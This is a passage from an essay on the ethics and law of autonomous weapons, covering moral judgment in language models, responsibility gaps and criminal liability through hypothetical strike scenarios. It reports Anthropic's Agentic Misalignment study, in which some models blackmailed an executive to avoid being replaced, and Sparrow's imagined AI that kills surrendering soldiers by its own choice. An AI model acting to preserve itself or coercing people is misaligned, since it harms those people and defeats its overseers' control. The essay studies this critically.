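Language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, can already give impressive answers to moral questions that nobody wrote rules for. In Dillion and colleagues' *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher.

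*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's, and found problems that such ratings can miss. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A weapon with this bias might answer "no" both to "Should I strike?" and to "Should I hold fire?" The researchers traced the biases to the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so newer models may not share them.

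These experiments count against the claim that a system without written moral rules cannot produce sensible moral answers. They are much weaker evidence about a weapon, because a written dilemma already contains the relevant facts, in words that a person chose. If somebody describes variant A to a model as "the crew has surrendered", the model is spared the hardest part, which is recognizing the surrender. The weapon in the radar hunt has to infer the surrender from a few warm shapes beside a truck. In variants C and D, its sensors do not record the facts that matter, so even perfect moral judgment would not help.

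A model may also give good answers for the wrong reasons. Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that researchers should test whether models respond to the morally relevant considerations, and not only whether their answers look appropriate. A model might recommend mercy because of what surrender means, or because texts that mention raised hands usually recommend mercy. Its answers could be the same in either case until it encountered a surrender that looked different from those in its training.

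A model can also give good moral advice and then act badly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic placed models from several developers in a simulated office, where they learned that they were about to be replaced. Some blackmailed an executive to prevent this, even after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical. The scenario was artificial, and Anthropic had designed it to leave the models few other options, but it shows that testing what a model says about right and wrong is not enough to predict what it will do.

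### Acting for the right reasons

The second argument of Purves and colleagues applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes. If the weapon always struck exactly the targets a conscientious soldier would, they think something would still be wrong, because it would not be acting for the right reasons.

The just war tradition, the body of thought on when and how people may fight, has long cared about soldiers' motives. Augustine and Aquinas both held that a soldier needs the right intention as well as a just cause. On most accounts, acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat something as counting in favour of an action. Purves and colleagues think that machines lack these states. They support their argument with two imaginary soldiers:

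- The sociopathic soldier is unmoved by the suffering of others. He takes no pleasure in killing, but he does not see anyone's death as a reason against it. He obeys the rules of war and kills only people he may kill.
- The racist soldier hates the enemy's ethnic group and joins the army for the chance to kill its members. The war happens to be just, and he too kills only people he may kill.

Purves and colleagues expect us to feel uneasy about sending either man to fight, even though neither does anything a good soldier would not do. They accept that a few sociopaths will always get into an army, because it is hard to screen them out. But they think it would be much worse for a government to choose to fight its wars with large numbers of sociopaths, and that deploying autonomous weapons is similar.

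The racist soldier is a poor comparison because he acts for a bad reason, whereas the weapon acts for none. Two of the original authors have since acknowledged this difference. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, write that the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, the same concern about reasons would favour replacing them with machines. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reason but may not. On this view, concern about reasons favours soldiers only if we compare the weapon with ideal soldiers.

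The sociopath is a closer match. But part of our unease about him is surely that we expect him to do something terrible once nobody is watching or his instructions run out. If we could be certain that he never would, the objection to sending him would be much weaker.

We cannot be certain of this in a real war, and the example is more convincing as an argument about gaps in instructions. A man who spares civilians only because his instructions mention them has no reason to spare anyone the instructions leave out. Similarly, the weapon in variant A would spare the crew if its protocol covered them, but the protocol does not, and nothing else restrains the weapon.

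The objection by Purves and colleagues that an autonomous weapon does not act for reasons is much stronger at a gap in the protocols than in the ordinary cases for which they devised it. In an ordinary case, we might also reply that a rifle does not act for reasons either, and nobody objects to rifles on that ground, because the person who fires it has the reasons. Similarly, an autonomous weapon's strike might express its commander's reasons for launching it. This reply works well when the weapon destroys an ordinary enemy radar, which the commander had a good reason to want destroyed. It fails in variant C, because nobody on the commander's side had any reason to destroy a truck full of their own soldiers.

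Purves and colleagues call their objection *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against using autonomous weapons but can be outweighed. It might be right to deploy such weapons if they made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They give the example of a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. This mine would select its victims without the right reasons, a fault that an ordinary mine lacks because it selects no one. It could still be a moral improvement, since an ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it.

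### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Whether fewer mistakes would outweigh the objection depends partly on how well soldiers behave. Arkin's case for lawful robots requires only that they behave better than soldiers, and Schieman notes that soldiers frequently break the law of war. Arkin relies mainly on the Army's Iraq survey, in which troops admitted to committing war crimes or to seeing them without reporting them. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the numbers "staggering".

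A robot would not shoot prisoners in revenge for a dead friend. It could also take risks that we would not ask of a person. If a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may fire because waiting a few more seconds could be fatal. A robot could wait, and if the car did contain a bomb, the army would lose a machine. The army could therefore require more certainty before the robot fired. This is an advantage in doubtful cases, including some that the protocols do not cover, and it does not require the robot to have judgment.

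The survey is less relevant to other kinds of gap. It is evidence that soldiers break rules they know, often under stress, but at a gap either no rule fits or the wrong one does. In variant D, the weapon's lack of anger does not make it any less likely to strike the crane. The Patriot crew also did not shoot down the Tornado out of anger.

Philosophical Disquisitions gives an example that favours the machine. A soldier with sound moral judgment is slow and picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a weapon that cannot use moral reasons does so only 5 per cent of the time. It seems perverse to prefer the soldier. But an average can hide what happens at a gap. Suppose that the weapon is wrong in 2 per cent of ordinary cases and 60 per cent of gaps, and that 50 of every 1,000 cases are gaps:

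- 950 × 0.02 = 19 mistakes in ordinary cases
- 50 × 0.60 = 30 mistakes at gaps

The weapon therefore makes 49 mistakes in 1,000 cases, or about 5 per cent, against the soldier's 200. If it is sent to a less familiar place, where 350 of every 1,000 cases are gaps, it makes 13 mistakes in ordinary cases and 210 at gaps, or 223 in all. If the soldier is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, the soldier now makes fewer mistakes than the weapon. With these figures, the two are equal when about 31 per cent of cases are gaps.

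The numbers are invented, but they show that Arkin could be right about most strikes and his critics right about gaps. Using the weapon for ordinary cases and a person for the rest would work only if something could tell the two apart in time, and the weapon cannot do this at a gap it does not recognise.

Arkin's comparison is also a better argument for researching autonomous weapons than for using them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons and that governments should not ban them yet. It does not claim that using them would be right, all things considered.

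### Whether reasons matter to the people killed

Many people will reply, much as Heller did about legal compliance, that only the result matters to the victims. The family of the crane driver in variant D would presumably choose the weapon that made fewer mistakes, and putting the right motives ahead of sparing more civilians is hard to defend.

Skerker and colleagues' answer concerns the rights of soldiers, not civilians. They suggest that people who join an armed force tacitly agree to a "martial contract", in which each gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy combatants, but only to agents who can understand what a human life is worth. A machine cannot understand this, they argue, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. A commander therefore cannot pass the permission to kill to a machine, and disrespects enemy soldiers by sending one to kill them. They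 offer this argument mainly to explain why many people find such weapons grotesque, and do not say whether the objection outweighs the lives the weapons might save.

Soldiers probably have not agreed to anything so specific. Leveringhaus points out that killing in war is already impersonal. An artillery crew fires towards enemy positions without knowing who will die. During NATO's war over Kosovo, bomber pilots flew at 15,000 feet and bombed coordinates they had been given, and he finds it hard to imagine that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. Much of modern warfare breaks the martial contract if the contract requires more than this. But if somebody in the chain only has to be able to appreciate the value of life, the commander and launch crew in the radar hunt may satisfy it.

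### The girl with the goats

Both Arkin and his critics often treat the law as the standard a good soldier meets. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes a case in *Army of None* (2018) in which soldiers did better than the law arguably required. In 2004 he was with a sniper team hiding on a ridge in Afghanistan, near the Pakistani border. A girl of about five or six with some goats walked slowly around the team and kept looking at them. The soldiers heard a noise that they later realised was probably a radio. She left, and Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards.

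When the soldiers later discussed what to do if something similar happened again, nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre writes that shooting her might have been lawful, because the law of war sets no minimum age for combatants and she was helping the enemy find the soldiers. He thinks a robot programmed to comply perfectly with the law would have shot her. A lawyer could reply that soldiers who can safely detain a child have no need to kill her, but the soldiers did not need this argument to know that shooting her would be wrong.

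Scharre's case shows that obeying the law is not enough, but it shows less clearly that the machine needs judgment. A programmer who had heard the story could add a rule against firing on small children. A weapon like Arkin's, which attacks only what its orders oblige it to attack, would have spared the girl anyway unless somebody had listed scouts as targets. But the soldiers, unlike the programmer, could recognise a case that nobody had told them about. The programmer's rule would not help with an old man forced to carry the radio.

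Leveringhaus builds a general argument on the fact that people can decline to fire. Soldiers have often held their fire under orders to engage. Once an autonomous weapon has selected a human target, it will carry out its programming, so nobody is left who could revise the decision to kill. He considers three challenges to this argument:

- Enemy combatants have no right not to be attacked, so it may be unclear why anyone should spare them. Leveringhaus replies that killing can be permissible and still undesirable, and that people sometimes hold fire out of pity or mercy.
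- Modern weapons have already made it hard to reconsider. He accepts this but points out that the pilot at 15,000 feet still has to decide to press the button. If a supervisor has almost no time to override a weapon, he thinks we should worry more about that weapon, not less about autonomous ones.
- If autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, that might justify losing the chance to decline. Leveringhaus concedes this, and concludes only that the gains would have to be large and that defenders of the weapons have to show them.

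In variant A, the law already requires holding fire. The argument adds more when the law permits firing, as when the weapon finds an ordinary enemy radar whose crew is asleep. A soldier may lawfully destroy the radar, and in this operation probably should, because the aircraft are coming. But a soldier who learned that the flight had been cancelled could spare the crew.

The freedom to decline is valuable only if people use it well. The same freedom allows a soldier to shoot prisoners against orders. Leveringhaus's concession seems right because, if we count the acts of mercy that autonomous weapons would prevent, we must also count the murders they would prevent.

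MacIntosh describes a similar objection, that a human should decide at the "last reconsideration moment", just before a weapon has its lethal effect. This is impossible in the radar hunt, because nobody can reconsider after launch.

### Whether the weapon decides anything

The philosopher Michael Robillard thinks the whole debate starts from a mistake. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, he rejects the arguments of both Purves and colleagues and Robert Sparrow, an earlier critic of autonomous weapons, because he argues that they treat the weapon as if it made real decisions while denying that it is an agent who could answer for them. In his view, if the weapon only carries out what its designers and users decided, the decisions are theirs, and we should ask about their reasons and judgment. If it really decides for itself, it is an agent, and we can no longer say that nobody with reasons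 of their own did the killing.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow looks for an objection that would apply even to weapons that could tell soldiers from civilians. Skerker and colleagues read him as arguing that an attacker must stand in a personal relationship to the people attacked, and that the robot's agency interrupts that relationship. They reply, much as Robillard would, that only a full moral agent could interrupt the relationship between the person who launched the weapon and its target, and that a full moral agent could have such a relationship itself.

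The best objection to Robillard is that something can act without carrying out a person's decision and without being a moral agent. A guard dog that bites the postman is not a moral agent, but its owner never decided that the postman should be bitten. The same is true of many things that people train or set in motion, including the classifier in variant D. Engineers chose the training images and the crew chose the area, and the strike resulted from those decisions, but nobody decided that the weapon should strike cranes.

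Robillard could answer that the owner did decide to leave a dangerous dog in the yard. That is true, and it is a good reason to direct moral criticism at people instead of machines. But Robillard would then have to give up the idea that the weapon carries out their decisions. In variant D, the commander and crew decided to send a weapon without knowing how it would respond to an unfamiliar truck. They can have good or bad reasons for that decision and use judgment in making it, but they cannot use judgment about the crane, because none of them knows it is there.

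## Moral responsibility when the operator is absent

Nobody on the commander's side knew about the crane in variant D when the weapon struck it, but people can be responsible for harm they neither saw nor intended. Suppose a driver parks on a hill, forgets the handbrake and goes home. An hour later, the car rolls away and injures a pedestrian. The driver's absence is no excuse, because the mistake was leaving the handbrake off.

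Responsibility for the crane is harder to assign if the commander, the crew and the engineers all took proper care. The result may be a *responsibility gap*, a harm that would be a wrong if a person had chosen it, but for which we cannot fairly hold anybody morally responsible. A gap in the protocol does not always produce a responsibility gap. We can still blame the crew if they knew that the protocol left out something important and launched the weapon anyway.

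### Explanation, blame, punishment and amends

The crane driver's family might want someone to explain the strike, accept the blame, face punishment or make amends. An explanation requires only somebody who can find out what happened. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues that the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The commander can give the reasons for launching the weapon, and engineers may be able to work out why it treated the crane as a radar. But nobody can give a reason for choosing the crane, because no person chose it. An operator who had selected it on a screen could at least say what they thought it was.

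It is normally unfair to blame people for what they could not control. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is not to blame if she was driving responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the problem. A driver whose car rolls away because she forgot the handbrake did have control, but only while parking. Similarly, we can blame an absent operator for launching a weapon, choosing bad settings or not checking the area first.

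Only blame for failing to step in requires an operator on the scene, or at least a working link. An inquiry could ask the officer on the USS Gettysburg why almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire. In the radar hunt, jamming made it impossible for the launch crew to call off the weapon, so an inquiry could not fault them for failing to do so.

Punishment normally requires someone who is to blame and for whom the penalty is a real loss. A machine does not meet these conditions, though an operator who was absent still can. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the worry that if programmers, commanders and machines all lack moral responsibility for a harm, there is nobody to punish for it.

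Making amends is the least demanding form of responsibility because it does not require anyone to have done wrong. An army can pay compensation, treat the injured and apologise even when nobody is to blame, so a victim's family may still be owed something.

### Matthias on machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that keep learning while people use them. As their behaviour changes, the people who designed, own or use them become less able to predict or control it. If blame requires control, it may be unfair to blame any of these people for what the machine does, and blaming the machine seems to make little sense.

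This argument applies only partly to the radar hunt. If the classifier stops learning before launch, engineers can test the exact system that will fly. However, Kneer and Christen report that some philosophers think a system too complex or opaque to understand can create a responsibility gap even if it has stopped learning.

The weakest step in Matthias's argument is the inference from unpredictability to lack of control. Someone who sets off fireworks in a dry forest cannot predict which tree will catch fire, but does control whether to light the fireworks. The argument is more convincing when people had no reason to expect the harm or could not have avoided it.

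### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error, and the system bombs them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much or because it wants to frighten other soldiers. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each:

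- *The programmer*: engineers designed the system to learn and to make its own choices, so they could not predict or control this one. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This step assumes that if a system acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does.
- *The commander*: an officer answers for what subordinates do in carrying out orders, but not for what they do against orders. This step assumes that the weapon is more like a disobedient subordinate than like an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place.
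- *The machine*: it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. If it could suffer, it would probably be a full moral agent whose life mattered too, and there would be no moral advantage in sending it to war instead of a soldier. This step assumes that only something we can punish can be morally responsible.

Sparrow's conclusion that using such weapons is wrong also depends on the premise that a just war requires someone who can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks we owe this to our enemies, because otherwise we treat them like vermin. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody responsible, and objects only to weapons that typically have this result. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, calls Sparrow's argument one of the most popular in-principle arguments against autonomous weapons.

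The case resembles variant A, except that Sparrow's aircraft understands that the soldiers are surrendering and decides to kill them, while the weapon in the radar hunt does not register the surrender. Sparrow writes that weapons that merely work without immediate human control raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. His argument is about future systems with something like beliefs, desires and values of their own. The radar-hunting weapon has none of these, so it is not autonomous in his sense, and his reasons for excusing the programmer and the commander do not apply.

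### Child soldiers and learner drivers

Sparrow's argument depends, even for the advanced machines he has in mind, on a middle range in which a machine is autonomous enough to relieve people of responsibility but not enough to be responsible itself. He compares such machines to child soldiers. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that this comparison counts against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children, and he and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the people these children killed.

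They also give a more ordinary example. Someone who lets a learner drive off alone in a car is not excused by the learner's partial competence, because it is negligent to entrust a dangerous task to someone who is not ready for it.

Simpson and Müller accept that children sometimes do terrible things for which nobody is fully responsible. They think one such case is the 1993 abduction and killing of a toddler by two ten-year-old boys in Britain, if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But nobody had armed those boys or sent them to fight, whereas armed forces choose to arm and launch a weapon, so this kind of responsibility gap is much harder to find in war.

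### Failures that a standard allows

Simpson and Müller think that a different gap does exist, because engineered systems can fail even when everyone has done their job. They use the term *tolerance level* for how reliable a system has to be, given its value, its cost and who would suffer if it failed. Suppose a bridge collapses. If a 7-ton truck crossed it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the cause was a once-in-300-years rain, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

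On one view, public authorities set the standard for an autonomous weapon, engineers build the weapon to meet it, and commanders use the weapon only in the conditions for which it was approved. Suppose the standard allowed one attack on a civilian for every 100 attacks on combatants. If everyone kept to it, then on this view nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death.

Someone may still owe the family something. Simpson and Müller draw a comparison with the malaria drug mefloquine, and imagine a standard that lets it cause hallucinations in up to 1 in 1,000 patients. A company that knowingly sells the drug within this limit is right to sell it and is not blameworthy, but it is still responsible and may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, makes a similar point about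 commanders, arguing that even justified decisions to harm people leave leaders with a moral burden they cannot pass to a machine.

An inquiry can learn very little from one strike about whether a weapon met its standard. One destroyed crane does not show whether the weapon makes too many mistakes, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug causes them at a rate above 1 in 1,000.

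A gap in the protocols is more like the exceptional rain if nobody had reason to expect a crane in the area. It is more like driving a 7-ton truck onto the bridge if the testers had tried the weapon only in empty desert and the commander sent it over a town. In the radar hunt, people live in the search area, so it was predictable that the weapon would encounter some heavy civilian vehicles, even if nobody could have predicted this one.

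### Who bears the risk

A low failure rate may still be unfair, since the attacking side's soldiers become safer while enemy civilians bear the risk of the weapon's mistakes. Simpson and Müller test this with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In a population of 20 million, each person has a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 deaths. Another policy reduces the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million:

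$$\frac{19{,}000{,}000}{19{,}000{,}000} + \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 1 + 10 = 11$$

The second policy saves nine more lives, but it seems wrong because it puts a minority in greater danger for the sake of everyone else.

Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons do not have to be like this if they meet two conditions. The weapons must expose enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Soldiers then gain more than civilians do, but civilians are also safer than before.

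An autonomous weapon can make civilians safer on average while putting some of them in much more danger. Suppose that an ordinary force exposes each of 100,000 civilians to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so we expect 10 deaths. An autonomous weapon reduces the risk to 1 in 50,000 for nearly everyone, but it mistakes cranes for radars, so the 100 crane drivers among them face a risk of 1 in 50. We now expect only about 4 deaths, but 2 of them are crane drivers. The crane drivers, whose risk is 200 times what it was, are in the same position as Lenman's minority.

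Simpson and Müller could reply that their second condition requires engineers to correct this weakness if they can. That is a good answer once somebody has discovered the weakness, but if nobody has recognised the gap in the protocols, nobody may know which civilians are bearing the extra risk.

### Schieman on shared responsibility

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that Sparrow misunderstands war by looking for one person who made the final choice. Soldiers do not fight for purely private ends, and they always share responsibility with the commanders who send them. Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq. With three others, Green planned and carried out the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl, and he killed her parents and her six-year-old sister.

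Green was plainly to blame. But the US Army had waived its rules to recruit him despite his criminal record, and he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. Schieman argues that his leaders were also to blame for leaving him in a combat role, and would have been negligent even if he had never killed the family. Commanders have to judge whether the people under them can use force properly, and are responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew.

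Schieman applies the same duty to weapons. The US Navy's Captor, which entered service in the late 1970s, was an undersea mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. It could make mistakes, so commanders were responsible for laying it where it would endanger little civilian traffic. Soldiers who lose communications can fall back on the commander's intent, but Schieman thinks it would be wrong to trust a weapon like Captor to do so. Its commander therefore has to restrict where, when and how it works. Schieman recommends that commanders who cannot tell how much moral understanding a more advanced weapon has assume that it has little.

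One objection to Schieman's use of Green is that if the leaders' blame was independent of Green's, replacing him with a machine would remove his share and leave theirs unchanged. Schieman answers that the machine is a tool, so it never had a share of the blame. This seems right for the weapon in the radar hunt, where people made all the decisions.

Schieman is less convincing on whether it is fair to blame commanders for what such weapons do. He replies "so much the worse for fairness", but Sparrow asks whether we can *justly* hold anyone responsible, so giving up on fairness concedes Sparrow's point. Schieman does not need to concede it in Green's case, because the leaders had clear warnings. But blaming a commander who had no warning and made reasonable checks would be scapegoating.

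### Miller on joint responsibility

Schieman gives commanders most of the responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the chain of command. Miller (2025) explains more precisely how several people can be responsible for one result. In his account, people act jointly when each does their part to achieve a shared end. Each is responsible for their own part and, together with the others, for the result.

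His example is a drone strike on a man laying a roadside bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All of them are jointly responsible for the killing, although military rules might make only the commander officially answerable. Sharing responsibility does not excuse any of them.

The account fits the commander and launch crew in the radar hunt well, because they shared the aim of destroying the radars. It is a weaker fit for an engineer who chose the confidence threshold years earlier and had never heard of this mission. Nobody shared the aim of killing a crane driver, so joint responsibility for that death must come from the risk these people took together. Miller accepts this, and holds leaders responsible for the harm if they deployed a weapon when they knew, or should have known, that its effects were unpredictable.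 He says designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

Miller also distinguishes responsibility for what has happened from responsibility for what should happen next. An armed force can give someone a new duty by changing their role, and that person is then answerable for neglecting it. This makes some responsibility gaps avoidable. If nobody had the job of checking which civilian vehicles a classifier might confuse with radars, the armed force can assign it to someone before the next mission. Miller would also prohibit weapons that people cannot override after activation, including the one in the radar hunt.

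### Answering for the risk

These replies suggest the simpler view that whoever launches a weapon, knowing it will eventually meet situations its protocol does not cover, is responsible for taking that risk. The commander in variant D chose to send an imperfect weapon over an inhabited area, and can therefore be responsible without having known about the crane.

If we accept that an artillery officer can answer for a risk rather than for each death, we can accept the same for this commander. Sparrow might object that the family still cannot point to anyone who decided that this driver should die. But that is also true when a shell lands on the wrong house, and Sparrow does not think ordinary long-range weapons create a responsibility gap.

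On this view, the commander is not to blame for every mistake the weapon makes. Suppose two commanders launch identical weapons after identical checks, with equally good reasons, and only one of the weapons hits a crane and kills someone. Neither commander was more careless, so it is hard to see why one should deserve more blame. But the commander whose weapon hit the crane owes the victim's family an explanation and amends. If both launches were reckless, both commanders deserve blame, even if one weapon hit only radars.

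### How people blame pilots and machines

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested how ordinary people judge such cases. They gave 720 online participants a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile strike would stop terrorists planning a suicide bombing but might kill a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the strike or cancels it. Each participant read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated how much blame it deserved from 0 to 100.

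Many participants refused to treat the machine as a moral decision-maker, with comments such as "it's a machine". This was true of 51 per cent of those who read about the drone and 29 per cent of those who read about the AI. The researchers excluded them, so the results describe only people who were willing to judge a machine morally. These are the percentages of the remaining participants who called each decision wrong:

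| Who decided | Cancelled the strike | Launched the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

Blame followed the same pattern. The pilot received more blame than the drone or the AI for cancelling and less for launching, though the differences were small. Blame for the two machines did not differ significantly.

In two further studies, Malle and colleagues tested whether people expected different things of pilots and machines by asking participants what the pilot, drone or AI *should* do. Between 80 and 83 per cent supported launching in each case. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2021), a later summary of such research, also reports that people apply the same norms to humans and machines.

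The researchers' preferred explanation is that the pilot is under command, so launching carries out a decision that superiors have approved and cancelling goes against it. To test this, they told some participants that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. Participants blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but the difference was only 8.5 points for the pilot with full authority. The evidence is tentative because this reduction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot shrank and was no longer significant.

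The commanders approved the strike in every version, but participants seem to have treated this as a better justification for the pilot than for a machine. They may have thought the pilot was following orders and the machine was acting independently. That fits the distinction between following an order and merely being guided by one, but calling the machine "autonomous" may also have made the command structure easier to forget.

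Malle and colleagues did not ask how much blame the commanders deserved, but Kneer and Christen asked about a commander's moral responsibility in a version of Sparrow's surrender case. A general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and it bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The aircraft was flown by an experienced human pilot in half of the scenarios and by an AI that could make its own decisions in the other half. Kneer and Christen analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, who rated the moral responsibility of the general and of the pilot or AI on a seven-point scale. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI responsible, and they partly excused the general who had relied on it.

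Other experiments suggest that this shift also occurs outside war. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that when people blamed one party more, they blamed the other less, whether each was a human or a machine. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, participants reported that their own responsibility for morally difficult decisions was lower when an AI system supported them.

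None of this shows who deserves the blame. If machines cannot be morally responsible, any blame people direct at the AI is misplaced, and a careless general may escape some of the blame he deserves. People may also blame a human who does not deserve it. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people want somebody to punish after a serious harm, and may settle on a scapegoat if nobody suitable is available. In the radar hunt, the scapegoat could easily be the member of the launch crew who pressed the button.

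### Who could have prevented each strike

In variant A, everyone involved could have foreseen the gap, because enemy soldiers sometimes surrender. Engineers could have partly closed it with a rule to hold fire whenever people stand outside the truck, and the commander could have insisted on that rule or chosen a weapon with a working link. If the commander rejected the rule because the enemy could easily exploit it, that choice might be defensible, but the commander would have to defend it to the crew's families. If nobody had discussed surrender, the commander and the officials who approved the weapon would be to blame for the oversight.

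In variant B, the crew could have seen from the protocol that the deadline might conflict with the limit on civilian harm. They could have asked about it, and the commander could have resolved it in one sentence. If the weapon strikes because the software happens to check the deadline last, the engineers and reviewers share the blame for letting the order of two lines of code decide a matter of civilian lives. If it holds fire and the surviving radar shoots down an aircraft, the person who put the civilians first is responsible for that choice, but probably not blameworthy.

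The engineers could have done little about variant C, since the weapon's sensors cannot detect who is driving. The staff who knew where friendly troops were operating were best placed to foresee the gap. They could have kept those troops out of the area for two hours, or warned them not to move captured radars. The troops' commander would share the blame for ignoring such a warning. If the troops had entered the area by accident and nobody could have known, there may be nobody to blame.

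In variant D, different people may have held the two facts needed to foresee the mistake. Engineers could have discovered that the classifier reacts strongly to any tall upright structure, but they did not know where the weapon would be used. The commander's staff could have found out about a nearby building site, but might not have known that a crane's boom could trigger a strike. Each group could truthfully say that it did not foresee the strike. Miller's proposal is most useful here, because an armed force that makes one officer responsible for bringing these facts together can no longer treat the mistake as nobody's responsibility.

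A weapon that detects a gap in its protocols does not become responsible for what it does next. Somebody chose its default action, so in variant B we can ask whether that choice was reasonable. When the weapon does not detect a gap, as in variants A, C and D, we usually have to ask whether somebody should have anticipated the situation, which is harder to establish. Ignorance excuses people only if they made a reasonable effort to find out. Otherwise, designers could protect themselves from blame by building weapons that detect fewer gaps.

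Once an armed force knows that its weapon has mistakenly struck a crane, the next commander who sends it unchanged over a building site also can't plead ignorance. This is true even though the weapon may still be unable to recognise a crane.

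## Legal liability and the record of what happened

A commander who cannot plead ignorance also has no legal defence in saying that the weapon was only following orders, because the weapon is not on trial. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which limits the defence of superior orders, applies to a crime "committed by a person". SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* calls it undisputed that machines cannot be held accountable for violations of the law of war.

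The claim may even harm the commander. If the weapon did exactly what its protocol required, the strike resulted from instructions that people wrote, approved and loaded. Heller argues that autonomous weapons do not decide anything, so whenever one kills, a human has decided to kill. That goes too far in variant D, where nobody decided to strike cranes, but a prosecutor would still look first for a human decision. If the weapon departed from its protocol because of a software fault, the claim is false, and investigators would turn to the engineers and maintenance staff.

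Launching the weapon helped to cause the death, but that alone does not make the commander a criminal. Legal responsibility also requires a link such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025).

### What the commander has to have known

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can normally convict only people who acted with intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

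The commander in variant D meant to launch the weapon but did not mean to kill a crane driver or know that the weapon would do so. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if the accused therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. Heller points out that an honest mistake is enough, even if it is grossly negligent. For example, a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, has not committed a war crime.

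A commander who knows that the weapon sometimes mistakes cranes for radars, and launches it over a building site hoping that it won't, is reckless. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I describes recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. The Protocol makes certain attacks war crimes if the attacker acts "wilfully", and the commentary counts recklessness as wilful. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) uses this broader standard and would allow a prosecution for recklessly sending into a city a weapon that cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets. Heller thinks the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge except in cases of command responsibility, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness. Whether the reckless commander is a war criminal may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

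Recklessness is harder to distinguish from knowledge when a commander launches many weapons. In the earlier example with twenty cranes, about 67 per cent of the classifier's detections were wrong. A commander who had seen that figure and launched one weapon would be acting recklessly, but could not know that it would hit the wrong vehicle. If the commander launched ten and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike would be $1 - 0.33^{10}$, or more than 99.99 per cent. Article 30 does not specify whether awareness that some wrong strike will occur is enough, or whether the commander must be aware of a particular one.

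### Several suspects and no criminal

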